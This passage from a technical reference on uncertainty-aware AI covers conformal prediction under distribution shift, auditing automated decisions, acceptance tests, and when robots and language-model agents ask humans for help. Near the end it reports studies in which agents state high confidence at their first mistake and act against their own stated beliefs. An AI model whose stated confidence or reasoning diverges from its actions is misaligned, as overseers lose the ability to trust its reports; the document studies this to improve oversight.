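
A change in what an image implies about a concept is harder to notice. If the new clinic's X-rays look the same as the old ones, the detector gives them the same q_k, and any uncertainty score calculated from the image also stays the same. Only labels from the new clinic can reveal the problem. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explicitly states the usual assumption that the images may change but the probability of a concept given an image does not. Some of the repairs below depend on this assumption.

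### Reweighting the calibration set

A conformal threshold loses its guarantee when new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remedies into three groups: reweighting the calibration examples, preparing for the worst case within a limited shift, and updating as new data arrive.

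Reweighting makes the calibration set resemble the new data. Suppose 90% of the calibration X-rays come from scanner A and 10% from scanner B. The prediction sets contain the true value for 95% of A's images but only 45% of B's, so overall coverage is 90%. At a new clinic that takes 90% of its images with scanner B, coverage at the same threshold is only 50%.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects this in three steps.

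1. Estimate the density ratio for each image, meaning how much more common such images are in the new data than in the calibration set. Here it is 0.9/0.1, or 9, for scanner B and 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, for scanner A. For less obvious differences, the builder can train a classifier to tell new images from calibration images. If it learns from equal numbers of each and gives an image an 80% chance of being new, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.
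2. Turn the ratios into shares. Each calibration image's share is its ratio divided by the sum of all the calibration ratios and the new image's own ratio.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the lowest score. The threshold is the score at which the total reaches 90%. If the calibration shares never reach 90%, because the new image has too large a share itself, the threshold is infinite and the set contains both values.

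This needs unlabelled images from the new setting but no new concept labels. Every kind of image in the new data must also occur in the calibration set, a condition called overlap. If the set contained no images from scanner B, there would be none to give more weight to. The guarantee also assumes correct ratios, and Aolaritei and colleagues note that these can be hard to estimate.

Large weights also reduce the useful size of the calibration set. A common estimate of that size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the scanner example, the useful size of a set of 1,000 calibration images is only about 123, because 100 of the images have most of the total weight.

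Aolaritei and colleagues avoid density ratios by setting limits on the shift in advance. Suppose a builder assumes that at most 5% of cases change arbitrarily and that the scores of the rest rise by at most 0.1. For an error level of 10%, the builder takes the score that covers 95% of the calibration examples instead of 90%, to allow for the cases that change arbitrarily, and then adds 0.1. If the share of such cases could be 10% or more, the threshold must be infinite and the system will ask about every case. The method's weakness is that it can't show whether the real shift stays within the chosen limits.

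### Updating the threshold as answers arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, published by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It changes the error level after every case:

next error level = current error level + γ × (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set did not contain the true value and 0 if it did. With a target of 10% and γ (gamma) at 0.01, a miss lowers the error level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.1 points. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses. If the error level falls to zero or below, the set contains both values.

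When the starting level equals a target of 10%, the average miss rate after T cases is guaranteed to be within

(0.9 + γ) / (γ × T)

of that target, whatever happens to the data. With γ at 0.01, this is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000. A γ of 0.05 tightens the first figure to 1.9 points, but makes the threshold jump about more.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested a related online method, in which a person and a model build the prediction set together. The method stayed close to its target coverage when the input became noisier and when the person changed strategy. A version with fixed thresholds drifted from the target and did not recover.

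The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the system could miss often during a sudden shift and make up for it later by asking about almost everything. The rule also needs the true value after each case, including the cases no person looked at. A bank may not learn which accounts were fraudulent until months later, and a hospital that automates the reading of bone spurs may never learn which readings were wrong.

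### Training an audit model

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use a small labelled sample from the new setting to learn where the old model fails. For a yes-or-no concept, the method works as follows.

1. Collect labelled cases from the new setting and split them at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, record whether the detector was right about each case. Train a second model, the audit model, to predict this. Its inputs can include the image, the detector's confidence, the disagreement in an ensemble and the distance from the training data.
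3. Replace the detector's probabilities. If the detector answers "present" and the audit model gives that answer a 60% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.60 for "present" and 0.40 for "absent".
4. Use the second part as the calibration set for ordinary conformal prediction with the new probabilities.

The audit model can catch a confident mistake. Suppose the detector gives a spur a q_k of 0.97 on an image from a new scanner, and the conformal threshold is 0.65. The original set contains only "present". If the audit model estimates that such answers are right 60% of the time, the new set contains both "present" and "absent", and the system asks a human. Platt scaling could not single out this image, because it changes every estimate of 0.97 in the same way.

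The 90% guarantee holds because the second part comes from the new setting. An ordinary conformal threshold calibrated on new labels would also have this guarantee, but Zhou and colleagues show why it is not enough. If a model has memorised 90% of the cases and fails on the rest, its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage while missing the true value in every unfamiliar case.

The tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar data. In one, a tumour classifier trained at one hospital received 90% of its images from that hospital and 10% from another, with 200 to 2,000 labelled images available for the repair. Every method reached 90% coverage overall, but standard conformal prediction fell well short of that on images where the classifier was unreliable. Retraining the classifier improved coverage on those images but made the prediction sets needlessly large, even for easy images. The audit model improved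 coverage on the hard images while keeping the sets about as small as the standard method's. Tests on artificial data and on photographs with reduced contrast gave similar results.

All these tests used final labels, and the method depends on the audit model. A second version sorts cases into groups by the audit model's score and aims for 90% coverage in each group. Suppose the detector is truly unreliable on 10% of cases, and the audit model puts 2% of all cases in the wrong group. The proven minimum for the unreliable group is then

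0.90 − 1.1 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.68

A small group of hard cases therefore needs a very accurate audit model, which is difficult to train from a few hundred labels.

### Adapting the bottleneck

Instead of moving the threshold, a builder can change the CBM itself. Choi and colleagues' method, CONDA, does this without any labels from the new setting. It works on CBMs that sit on top of a large pretrained model and represent each concept as a direction in that model's output. Two classifiers that use no concepts first assign each new image a provisional label, taken from whichever is more confident. CONDA then makes three changes:

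1. It adjusts the concept directions so that the concept scores for each provisional class resemble that class's scores in the original data.
2. It retrains the task predictor on the provisional labels.
3. It adds new concepts to capture what the old ones miss.

The builder needs the average and spread of the original concept scores for each class, but not the original images. The table shows accuracy on shifted data, averaged over classes, for two kinds of CBM. One uses a general list of named concepts and the other learns its concepts from data.

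| Test | Better provisional labeller | Named concepts, before and after | Learned concepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 84.1% | 82.6%, 84.4% | 89.8%, 85.1% |
| Birds on new backgrounds | 61.1% | 32.0%, 60.7% | 45.0%, 61.1% |
| Objects in new contexts | 94.7% | 84.5%, 93.7% | 90.5%, 93.8% |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 93.7% | 89.7%, 91.2% | 95.0%, 92.5% |

In these four tests, adaptation brought each CBM's accuracy close to that of the better of the two classifiers that produced the provisional labels. Accuracy therefore rose greatly where the CBM had been worse than that classifier and fell where it had been better. On a fifth dataset, with 100 classes, the learned-concept model lost 1.5 points but remained far more accurate than both classifiers. Before adapting a CBM, a builder should therefore compare it with the source of its provisional labels on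 a few cases with true labels.

Which of the three changes helps most depends on the type of shift. For low-level shifts, adjusting the concept directions accounted for most of the improvement, and it sometimes worked better alone than with the other two changes. For new backgrounds, retraining the task predictor helped most.

These results measure final accuracy, not concept accuracy. A direction that represented "bone spur" before adaptation may represent something slightly different afterwards, and no person has labelled the added concepts. The first change could also remove the signal a trigger relies on, since it makes scores on unfamiliar images look like scores on familiar ones. Anyone who adapts a CBM should check its concepts against new labels and recalibrate every threshold.

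Later work has not removed these difficulties. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that strengthens useful concepts that respond too weakly and masks misleading ones, without changing the model's weights. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compares methods for adapting a widely used vision-language model and finds that the best method depends on the kind of shift. Methods that adjust the network's normalisation layers did well on corrupted images but were less competitive on other shifts. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) identifies unreliable self-supervision as the general problem with adapting an ordinary model without labels.

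### Switching policy when cases look unfamiliar

Learned deferral rules, like the models they supervise, are less reliable on unfamiliar data. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore argue that a system should change its policy when a case looks unfamiliar. The work comes from Feedzai, a fraud detection software company. Pearson's 2024 thesis of the same title describes the experiments in detail.

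The data were a million synthetic bank account applications. An initial model flagged about 29,000 as suspicious, of which 12% were fraudulent. Each system under test either decided a flagged case or passed it to a simulated person. The systems trained on three months of data, used a fourth month for calibration and were tested on a later month in which Pearson had added noise to 20% of the cases.

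The system that switches policy estimates how common each application's features are among known frauds and among known legitimate applications. If they are too rare in both groups, the conformal set is empty, which here does indicate an unfamiliar case because the score measures closeness to known examples. The system sends unfamiliar cases to people, preferring the people with the best average record, and handles the rest by ordinary learning to defer. For each batch, an optimiser keeps every person's workload within a limit and adjusts the cutoff for unfamiliarity to match.

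A second system keeps a single policy but makes its estimates more cautious in unfamiliar regions. The table shows the average penalty for mistakes per 100 cases when five people could take 40% of the work. A missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongly rejected application as 0.056.

| Noise | Learning to defer | Unfamiliar cases to people, the rest to the model | Cautious estimates | Switching policy |
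|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.17 | 5.18 |
| Medium | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.41 | 5.25 |
| High | 5.89 | 5.75 | 5.48 | 4.83 |

Under high noise, switching cut the cost by 18% compared with learning to defer. Switching did better under high noise than under low noise, probably because heavy noise is easier to recognise. Nearly all the heavily altered cases produced empty sets.

Neither simple policy won in all 500 combinations of settings. Learning to defer beat the rule in the third column about 94% of the time when noise was mild and people could take at least 40% of the cases. Under medium and high noise, that rule won about 78% of the time.

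These results are limited because the people were simulated and a formula set their error rates. Real staff might find the altered applications as confusing as the model did. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023), which proposed an earlier scheme of this kind, notes that an algorithm may still outperform a person on cases that are only slightly unfamiliar, so builders should tune the cutoff.

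Handing over cases also only works if people have time to review them. They could take twice as many cases as Pearson had altered, but if a new scanner makes every X-ray look unfamiliar, no cutoff will keep the workload manageable. The clinic will then have to add staff, delay cases or stop automating.

The study does not use concepts, but a CBM could use the same design. The system would first check whether the whole input looks unfamiliar and, if so, send the case to a person or ask about every important concept. It would use the separate concept triggers only on familiar inputs.

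### The feedback trap

Most of these repairs need labels from the new setting. People already provide some when they answer the trigger's requests, but only for the cases it flags, so errors in unflagged cases never enter the records.

Suppose a system reads 10,000 X-rays a month, asks staff about 2,000 and is wrong on 100 of the others. A new scanner raises the 100 errors to 1,000, but the detector is confident in all 1,000 cases. The staff still receive 2,000 requests and find the usual number of mistakes in them, so they see no sign that errors have increased.

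Adaptive conformal inference works especially badly with such records. A set that contains both values can never miss, so every answered request of this kind counts as a success. The method then makes the sets smaller, which leads to fewer requests. If the threshold falls below 0.5, empty sets appear, and these always count as misses, so the threshold rises again. For a yes-or-no concept, the threshold therefore settles near 0.5, where nearly every set contains exactly one value and the system makes almost no requests.

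The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the cases the system handled alone. If they find no errors in 300 such cases, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of 300 correct cases in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. One error in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. If 5% of the X-rays come from a new scanner, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Finding no errors in 15 cases shows only that the error rate on that scanner is below about 18%. A builder can audit unusual groups more heavily, as long as the system records each case's chance of selection. If auditors check one in 100 ordinary cases and one in five from the new scanner, each error they find represents 100 cases in the first group and five in the second.

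Auditors should give their own value for the concept before they see the detector's. Bogani and colleagues' participants saw the model's values first and, when judging sparrows, left two thirds of the wrong ones unchanged. If auditors notice only two thirds of the errors, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.5%, not 1%.

The audited cases can also supply labels for the repairs. For a calibration set or an audit model, the builder should combine them with the answers people gave when the system asked, weighted to account for each case's chance of receiving a label. For adaptive conformal inference, it is simplest to update on randomly selected cases, sampled at the same rate whether or not the system asked a person. This makes updates less frequent. A 5% sample of 10,000 cases gives 500 updates, which with γ at 0.05 guarantees coverage within 3.8 percentage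 points of the target. A sample of the final decisions is also worth auditing, because if the link between concept and label changes, those decisions can be wrong even when the concept estimates are correct.

### An acceptance test

Before putting a trigger into use, a builder can test it on shifted data with known concept values. All thresholds should be fixed beforehand, using only the data that will be available when the system starts work. A useful test includes at least these datasets:

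- familiar cases that played no part in training or calibration;
- noisy or blurred cases at several strengths, all still readable by a person;
- cases with new backgrounds, or with concepts that usually occur together appearing apart;
- cases from a real new site, such as another hospital, labelled by that site's own staff;
- a mixture of familiar cases with 10% or 20% shifted ones, scored separately for each group.

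Tests of the trigger should include shifts other than heavy noise, because Pearson's results suggest that heavy noise is the easiest shift to recognise. Unlike artificial distortions, labels from the new site can reveal that a concept's meaning has changed there.

The builder should report four measures for each concept. The table gives an invented example for bone spurs, with 1,000 X-rays in each dataset and a person who answers 95% of questions correctly.

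| Measure | Familiar | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimates before any requests | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong estimates that the trigger flags | 35 | 50 |
| Right estimates that the trigger flags | 115 | 200 |
| Automation rate: share of estimates used without a request | 85% | 75% |
| Unflagged error rate: share of those estimates that are wrong | 1.8% | 20% |
| False alarm rate: share of right estimates that the trigger flags | 12% | 25% |
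| Accuracy after correction | 97.8% | 83.8% |

In this example, the trigger fails under shift even though uncertainty rises and the system makes 250 requests instead of 150. It flags 25% of the wrong estimates and 25% of the right ones, so choosing X-rays at random would have worked equally well. The average uncertainty would not have revealed this failure.

The test should compare the concept trigger with two simpler ones: one that hands over a case when the final answer is uncertain, and one that does so when a general detector flags the input as unfamiliar. All three should use the same amount of people's time, so that the builder can compare the accuracy of the final decisions. For example, if grading a whole X-ray takes two minutes and checking one concept takes 20 seconds, one full handover takes as long as six concept checks.

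Testing how well a system recognises unfamiliar inputs does not replace this comparison. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best strategy for recognising such inputs differs from the usual scores for epistemic uncertainty. A system can also read an unfamiliar image easily and get a familiar one wrong.

Any of these results should count as failure:

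- On any shifted dataset, the upper 95% limit for a concept's unflagged error rate exceeds the maximum the builder set in advance. A maximum of 1% requires at least 300 unflagged cases with no errors, and a maximum of 5% requires at least 59.
- The trigger flags wrong estimates no more often than right ones.
- Real people's corrections do not make the final decisions more accurate.
- One of the simpler triggers gives decisions at least as accurate for the same human time.
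- The system meets its error limit only by asking about so many cases that it saves no work.

The first failure means that the system should not decide such cases alone. The fourth is less serious, since the builder can use the simpler trigger instead. If only one concept fails, the system can ask a person about that concept every time and keep automating the others, provided people can judge it reliably. The test covers only the shifts it included, so the random audits have to continue as long as the system is in use.

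## Timing the request when a system acts step by step

An acceptance test on separate X-rays doesn't measure the timing of requests. A robot or software agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situations it faces next. In such a system, a trigger that flags the right concept can still fail by firing too often or too late.

### What changes when decisions follow one another

Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 50-step task has a 61% chance of containing no mistakes.

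Steps are rarely independent, so multiplying even perfectly calibrated confidences in each step doesn't give the right chance of finishing the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% is calibrated for both, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the true chance of completing the task is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

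Successive inputs are also not exchangeable, because the system's actions help determine them. For example, what a robot's camera sees next depends on which way the robot turns. Two hundred camera frames from one run therefore can't be treated as 200 exchangeable calibration examples, and a conformal threshold calculated from them has no coverage guarantee.

False alarms add up over a run, just as errors do. If a trigger has a 1% chance of firing wrongly at each step and the steps are independent, 87% of 200-step runs (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) will have at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms tend to come in bursts. If each burst lasts ten steps, the same 1% rate produces false alarms in only about 18% of runs.

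A request for help is useless if the human can't answer before the system has to act. Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 metres per second, its trigger takes 2 seconds to detect an uncertain concept, and a remote operator then needs 8 seconds to understand the situation. The vehicle will travel 150 metres before the operator can answer.

The probability of failure is therefore not enough to decide when to ask. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating the intervention advantage, which is the expected result of stepping in now minus the expected result of carrying on. Suppose two runs each have a 40% chance of failing. In the first, an answer now would raise the chance of success from 60% to 95%. In the second, the robot has already dropped a glass, and an answer would raise the chance only to 62%. If a request is worth making only when it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage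 points, the robot should ask only in the first run.

### Asking when several actions look plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a conformal trigger for robots that plan with a language model. The robot asks for help when a conformal set contains more than one action. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, the set may contain an action for each bowl, in which case the robot asks for help.

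1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, or stops the robot if the right action is missing.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole runs. Each calibration run's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct action at any step. If the correct actions in a run received 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the score is 0.4. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If that score is 0.15, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.15 at each step of a new run. It drops the correct action at some step only if the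 run's score is below 0.15, which happens in at most one run in ten.

The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within them need not be. Calibrating on whole runs also requires fewer examples than calibrating each step separately. Splitting a 10% error allowance over 200 steps leaves 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 examples for a finite threshold, compared with nine for whole runs. But each run's score is set by its worst step, so long runs tend to produce low thresholds and many questions. The method helps most when difficult steps cluster in a few runs.

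Ren and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials (95% interval about 60% to 84%), compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so it needed a person available in nearly every trial. A simpler rule with uncalibrated probabilities, tuned to make equally good plans, asked on 72% of steps and in every trial.

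A second test used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. Its plans were right 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. It also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately. A concept trigger is meant to catch errors in that description. Without one, if the vision system reports a metal bowl as plastic, the language model may choose the microwave with full confidence, and the robot won't ask for help.

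### Fewer needless questions and larger teams

KnowNo asks many unnecessary questions. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) reduced them in *Introspective Planning* by giving the language model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity and safety. To build the examples, they showed the model which options people considered valid and had it explain why. For a new instruction, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model reasons through the new case before assigning probabilities to the options.

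The table compares the methods on 200 household instructions using GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. The two conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning with a conformal set | Introspective planning without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options included what the user wanted | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Robot asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Robot asked although the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
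| Robot was wrong when it didn't ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Options included one that didn't fit the instruction | 51.0% | 27.5% | 5.5% |

The third row is a share of the clear instructions, and the fourth is a share of the cases in which the robot was certain. KnowNo came close to its overall target but was wrong in more than a third of the cases it handled alone. Conformal sets have the same problem with single concepts.

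The last column is the most surprising, because the model did best when it listed the valid options itself. Part of the difference comes from the 85% target, which allows the conformal versions to miss the user's intention 15% of the time. The version without a conformal set has no guarantee, and a builder cannot set its error rate, but it is still worth testing if the builder has a capable model.

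*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo to teams of robots. The robots choose their actions in turn, and each has its own conformal set, so a supervisor can see which robot needs help. The calibration score is the lowest probability across all robots and steps.

In simulated household tasks with up to 15 robots and a target of 90%, the plans were right 94.6% of the time, and the robots needed help on 4.4% of decisions. With the smaller Llama 2-7b model, they needed help on 25%. Even at the 4.4% rate, three robots making ten decisions each would need help at least once in about 74% of missions if the requests were independent.

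An uncertain robot can first ask its teammates to choose again in a different order. This removed the uncertainty in two of five cases with three robots. Reordering saves a person's time, but repeating it until a robot becomes certain selects for confidence, which may weaken the guarantee. The main results did not use this option. Wang and colleagues also assume that the robots know where every object is and carry out each action without error.

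### Moving the question from actions to concepts

All three methods put the uncertainty on actions. A builder could apply calibration over whole runs to concepts instead.

1. In each calibration run, let the system act on the true concept values. Record the lowest probability that the detector gives to a true value, across all concepts and steps.
2. Calculate the threshold from these scores, as in KnowNo.
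3. At each step of a new run, keep every concept value that reaches the threshold, and run the task predictor on every remaining combination.
4. If all the combinations lead to the same action, take it. If they lead to different actions, or if a concept has no value left, ask a person about a concept that could settle the matter.

Suppose a robot can't tell which of two opponents to chase. If both are to its left, chasing either one means turning left, so it can turn without asking. It needs an answer only when the opponents are in different directions.

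With a target of 90%, the sets contain the true concept values throughout at least 90% of runs. In those runs, every action the system takes without help is the one it would have chosen given the true concept values. This follows from KnowNo's proof and needs similar assumptions. The new runs must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and people must answer correctly. The task predictor must also choose well when its concepts are right, as it did on the real robots in the tag study. None of the three studies tests this arrangement.

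The main gain is that the sets would cover errors in perception, which KnowNo assumes don't occur. Each answer could also stay useful for longer. An answer about which object to move no longer helps once the robot has moved it, but one answer about Strategy would apply for a whole game of tag. The person would also only need to know what is in front of the robot, not what the robot can do.

The drawback is that many more estimates have to be right. Five concepts over 200 steps make 1,000 estimates per run, and a single confident mistake gives the whole run a low score. If more than a tenth of the calibration runs contain such a mistake, the threshold will be so low that the sets exclude almost nothing. The robot would then ask for help whenever the concepts affected its action. Someone also has to label every concept at every step of the calibration runs, though one label can cover many steps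 for slow-changing concepts.

### Learning when to ask from occasional corrections

Both the robot's surroundings and the person's behaviour can change. In interactive imitation learning, a robot copies a person's demonstrations and receives corrections while it works. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConformalDAgger, a method for deciding when the robot should ask for help in this setting. The method builds an interval around the robot's planned movement, and the robot asks for help when the interval becomes too wide.

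The system updates the interval whenever it sees what the person would have done:

next width = current width + (γ / p) × (miss − target miss rate)

This is an adaptive conformal update for occasional responses. A miss means that the person's movement fell outside the interval, and p is the probability of seeing that movement at a given step. If the person responds on a fifth of steps, each response counts five times. Without a response, the interval's width stays the same. The guarantee again holds only over the long run, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot tasks are finite.

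In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, which the simulated expert later changed. Before the change, the expert provided input on about 20% of steps. After it, ConformalDAgger raised this to about 60%, while a trigger based on disagreement between three models stayed near 30%. The extra input helped the robot learn the new goal faster. In a test on a real robot arm, a person first wiped a whiteboard in straight lines and then switched to a zigzag. After the switch, ConformalDAgger again requested more help than the three-model trigger, and the robot learned a clearer zigzag.

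The ensemble did not detect the change of goal because its input stayed the same, and its models still agreed on the old goal. ConformalDAgger detected it because the expert intervened at random on a fifth of steps, whether or not the robot asked for help, and these corrections served as audits.

When the researchers changed the robot's surroundings instead, by moving its starting position, ConformalDAgger lost its advantage and performed about as well as the ensemble. The study therefore supports this method for changes in what people want, but not yet for a new scanner or a new robot body.

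TRANSIC, a 2024 method for transferring robot skills from simulation to the real world, leaves the timing to a human operator, who watches the robot and takes over when it seems to be going wrong. The robot then learns from these corrections. This approach needs no uncertainty score, and the operator can catch mistakes that the robot would make confidently. But someone has to watch all the time, which removes much of the benefit of automation. The approach suits a trial period in which the builder is still collecting corrections. The builder can later use those records to check which failures a trigger would have caught.

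### Detecting failure while a robot runs

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models have no named concepts to ask about, so researchers have built separate detectors for signs of failure. *SAFE* (2025) calculates a failure score from the model's internal activity and compares it with a threshold that changes during the run, an approach that *SAFECAST* (2026) extends.

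A changing threshold makes sense because a score that is normal while a robot reaches for an object may be alarming once the robot should be holding it. Conformal methods can set the thresholds for all steps together. The builder records scores from successful runs and finds a threshold curve that 95% of new successful runs should stay below from start to finish. This limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs, however many steps they contain. With a fixed false-alarm rate per step, the builder of a 200-step system would need a rate of about 0.026% to meet the same limit.

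Such a curve limits false alarms but not missed failures, and it depends on new successful runs resembling the old ones. *SAFECAST* aims to make the detector more robust to shifts between them by training and calibrating it on deliberately altered cases.

Other work tries to warn of failure earlier. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of an action rather than recognising a failure in the image, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also aims to predict failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses perturbations to estimate what the model has not learned.

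A failure detector can complement a trigger based on concept uncertainty. It raises an alarm when the run is going badly but doesn't identify the cause. If one concept is uncertain at that moment, the system can ask a human about it. If every concept estimate looks certain, one of them may be wrong, or the fault may lie outside the concepts, so the system should hand over control completely.

### Language-model agents

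Software agents built on language models also work in long sequences of steps, searching for information, using tools and acting on the results. Lin and colleagues tested which signals predict whether such an agent will succeed.

One test used 300 questions that required looking up several facts, usually in about three steps. The other used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task such as putting an object in its place. At every step, the agent stated how confident it was in the current action and how likely the whole task was to succeed. The table shows how well each signal separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

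| Signal | Questions, Qwen2.5-32B | Household, Qwen3.5-9B | Household, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

In the household tasks, the number of steps taken predicted failure better than the agent's stated chance of success. Llama failed more often when it stated a higher chance. Step count works because successful runs finish early, while failing runs continue towards the step limit. But it can't provide an early warning, because at step 10 every unfinished run has the same count.

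On the questions, the differences between the signals in the table were too uncertain to show that stated chance ranked runs better than step count. When Lin and colleagues repeated that test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, its stated chance did rank runs better, but the model was also more overconfident than the smaller one. Overconfidence grew towards the end of runs in all four combinations of model and task. In the last ten steps of the household tasks, the average stated chance of success exceeded the actual rate by 42 percentage points for Qwen and 83 for Llama.

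#### How early the first mistake comes

ALFWorld includes a planner that calculates how many steps remain to the goal. Lin and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it made the remaining plan longer, which let them find each run's first mistake.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the first mistake | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in that action | 0.86 | 0.84 |
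| Agent later made up the lost ground | 60% | 63% |
| Task still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

In a 40-step run, these positions are about step 14 and step 8. Stated confidence at the first mistake gave little warning. Llama got about 96% of all steps right, and its stated confidence was typically 11 to 13 points lower than that, or around 0.84. It was therefore about as confident in its first mistake as in an ordinary step.

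Most agents recovered from the mistake but then ran out of steps. A person who answered at step 8 could have saved most of those steps, but a warning near the end would have been useless. These were small models, far weaker than the best current agents, so the success rates are out of date. It is still worth testing any agent to see whether its warnings come long after its mistakes.

#### Uncertainty about beliefs

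The agents reported one signal about the action and one about the final result, but none about an intermediate belief. An agent that wrongly believes the mug is in the cupboard may still be right to be confident that opening the cupboard is the best next action.

For agents that operate a computer through screenshots, Lin and colleagues separate grounding uncertainty (whether the agent has identified the right button) from decision uncertainty (whether pressing it is right). Grounding is close to what this reference calls a concept. The decision uncertainty score can be low even when the grounding is wrong.

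*Agent-BRACE* (2026) comes closest to a concept bottleneck for language-model agents. One model maintains a list of statements about the world, each with a verbal label for how certain it is. A second model chooses the next action from the goal, this list and the latest observation. A person could correct a doubtful statement such as "the mug is probably in the cupboard". But because the second model also receives the latest observation, it can bypass the list, so a builder would have to check that corrections change its actions.

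An agent's actions may not always follow its beliefs. Lin and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues in which agents' actions drifted away from their stated beliefs over long tasks. Singh and colleagues use this gap as a warning sign. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies it by training probes to read beliefs from a model's internal activity and by altering both the text and that activity. A correction test for agents could use the same kind of intervention to change one belief while leaving the rest alone, then check whether the next action changes accordingly.

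### Designing the request

#### How long to wait before asking

A trigger can fire at the first uncertain step or wait for several in a row. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, requiring two uncertain steps in a row reduces the share of 200-step runs with a false alarm from 87% to about 2%. The real reduction will be smaller because uncertain steps cluster.

Waiting also delays the request and can miss real errors. At ten estimates per second, waiting for five uncertain steps adds about half a second, during which the vehicle travels 7.5 metres. If the trigger has a 60% chance of detecting a real error on each step, independently of the other steps, it has only a 36% chance of detecting it on both of the next two.

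How uncertainty changes over time may be more useful than a count of uncertain steps. Lin and colleagues cite a navigation study by Darabi and colleagues in which patterns in the uncertainty preceded failures such as moving back and forth, getting stuck or taking longer detours. A sensible system would take a minor precaution at the first uncertain step, such as slowing down, and call a person only if the uncertainty persists.

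#### What to do while waiting

The system needs an action that is acceptable whatever the answer is, and conformal sets can help to find one. If the set for an object ahead contains both "plastic bag" and "child", braking is acceptable in either case, but driving on is acceptable only if the object is a bag.

If the vehicle brakes at 3 metres per second squared as soon as it detects the problem, it travels 30 metres during detection and 37.5 metres while braking. It stops after 67.5 metres, before the operator has finished assessing the situation, instead of travelling 150 metres at full speed.

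Stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash, and a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan may burn something. If no action is acceptable for every plausible value of an uncertain concept, the system has to ask a human earlier or avoid such situations. A builder can also block irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, while an important concept is uncertain.

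#### What to show the person

KnowNo shows the person the remaining options in plain language. Wang and colleagues' system also shows the task description and the robots' previous actions. Both help, but extra material takes time to read. For a concept request, the person needs to see the relevant object, what happened in the few seconds before the request, the plausible values, a "can't tell" option and the time left to answer.

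The options a system offers must fit the instruction. In Liang and colleagues' test, about half of KnowNo's sets included one that didn't. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers cola, lemonade or an apple, the person has to work out whether the robot has misunderstood.

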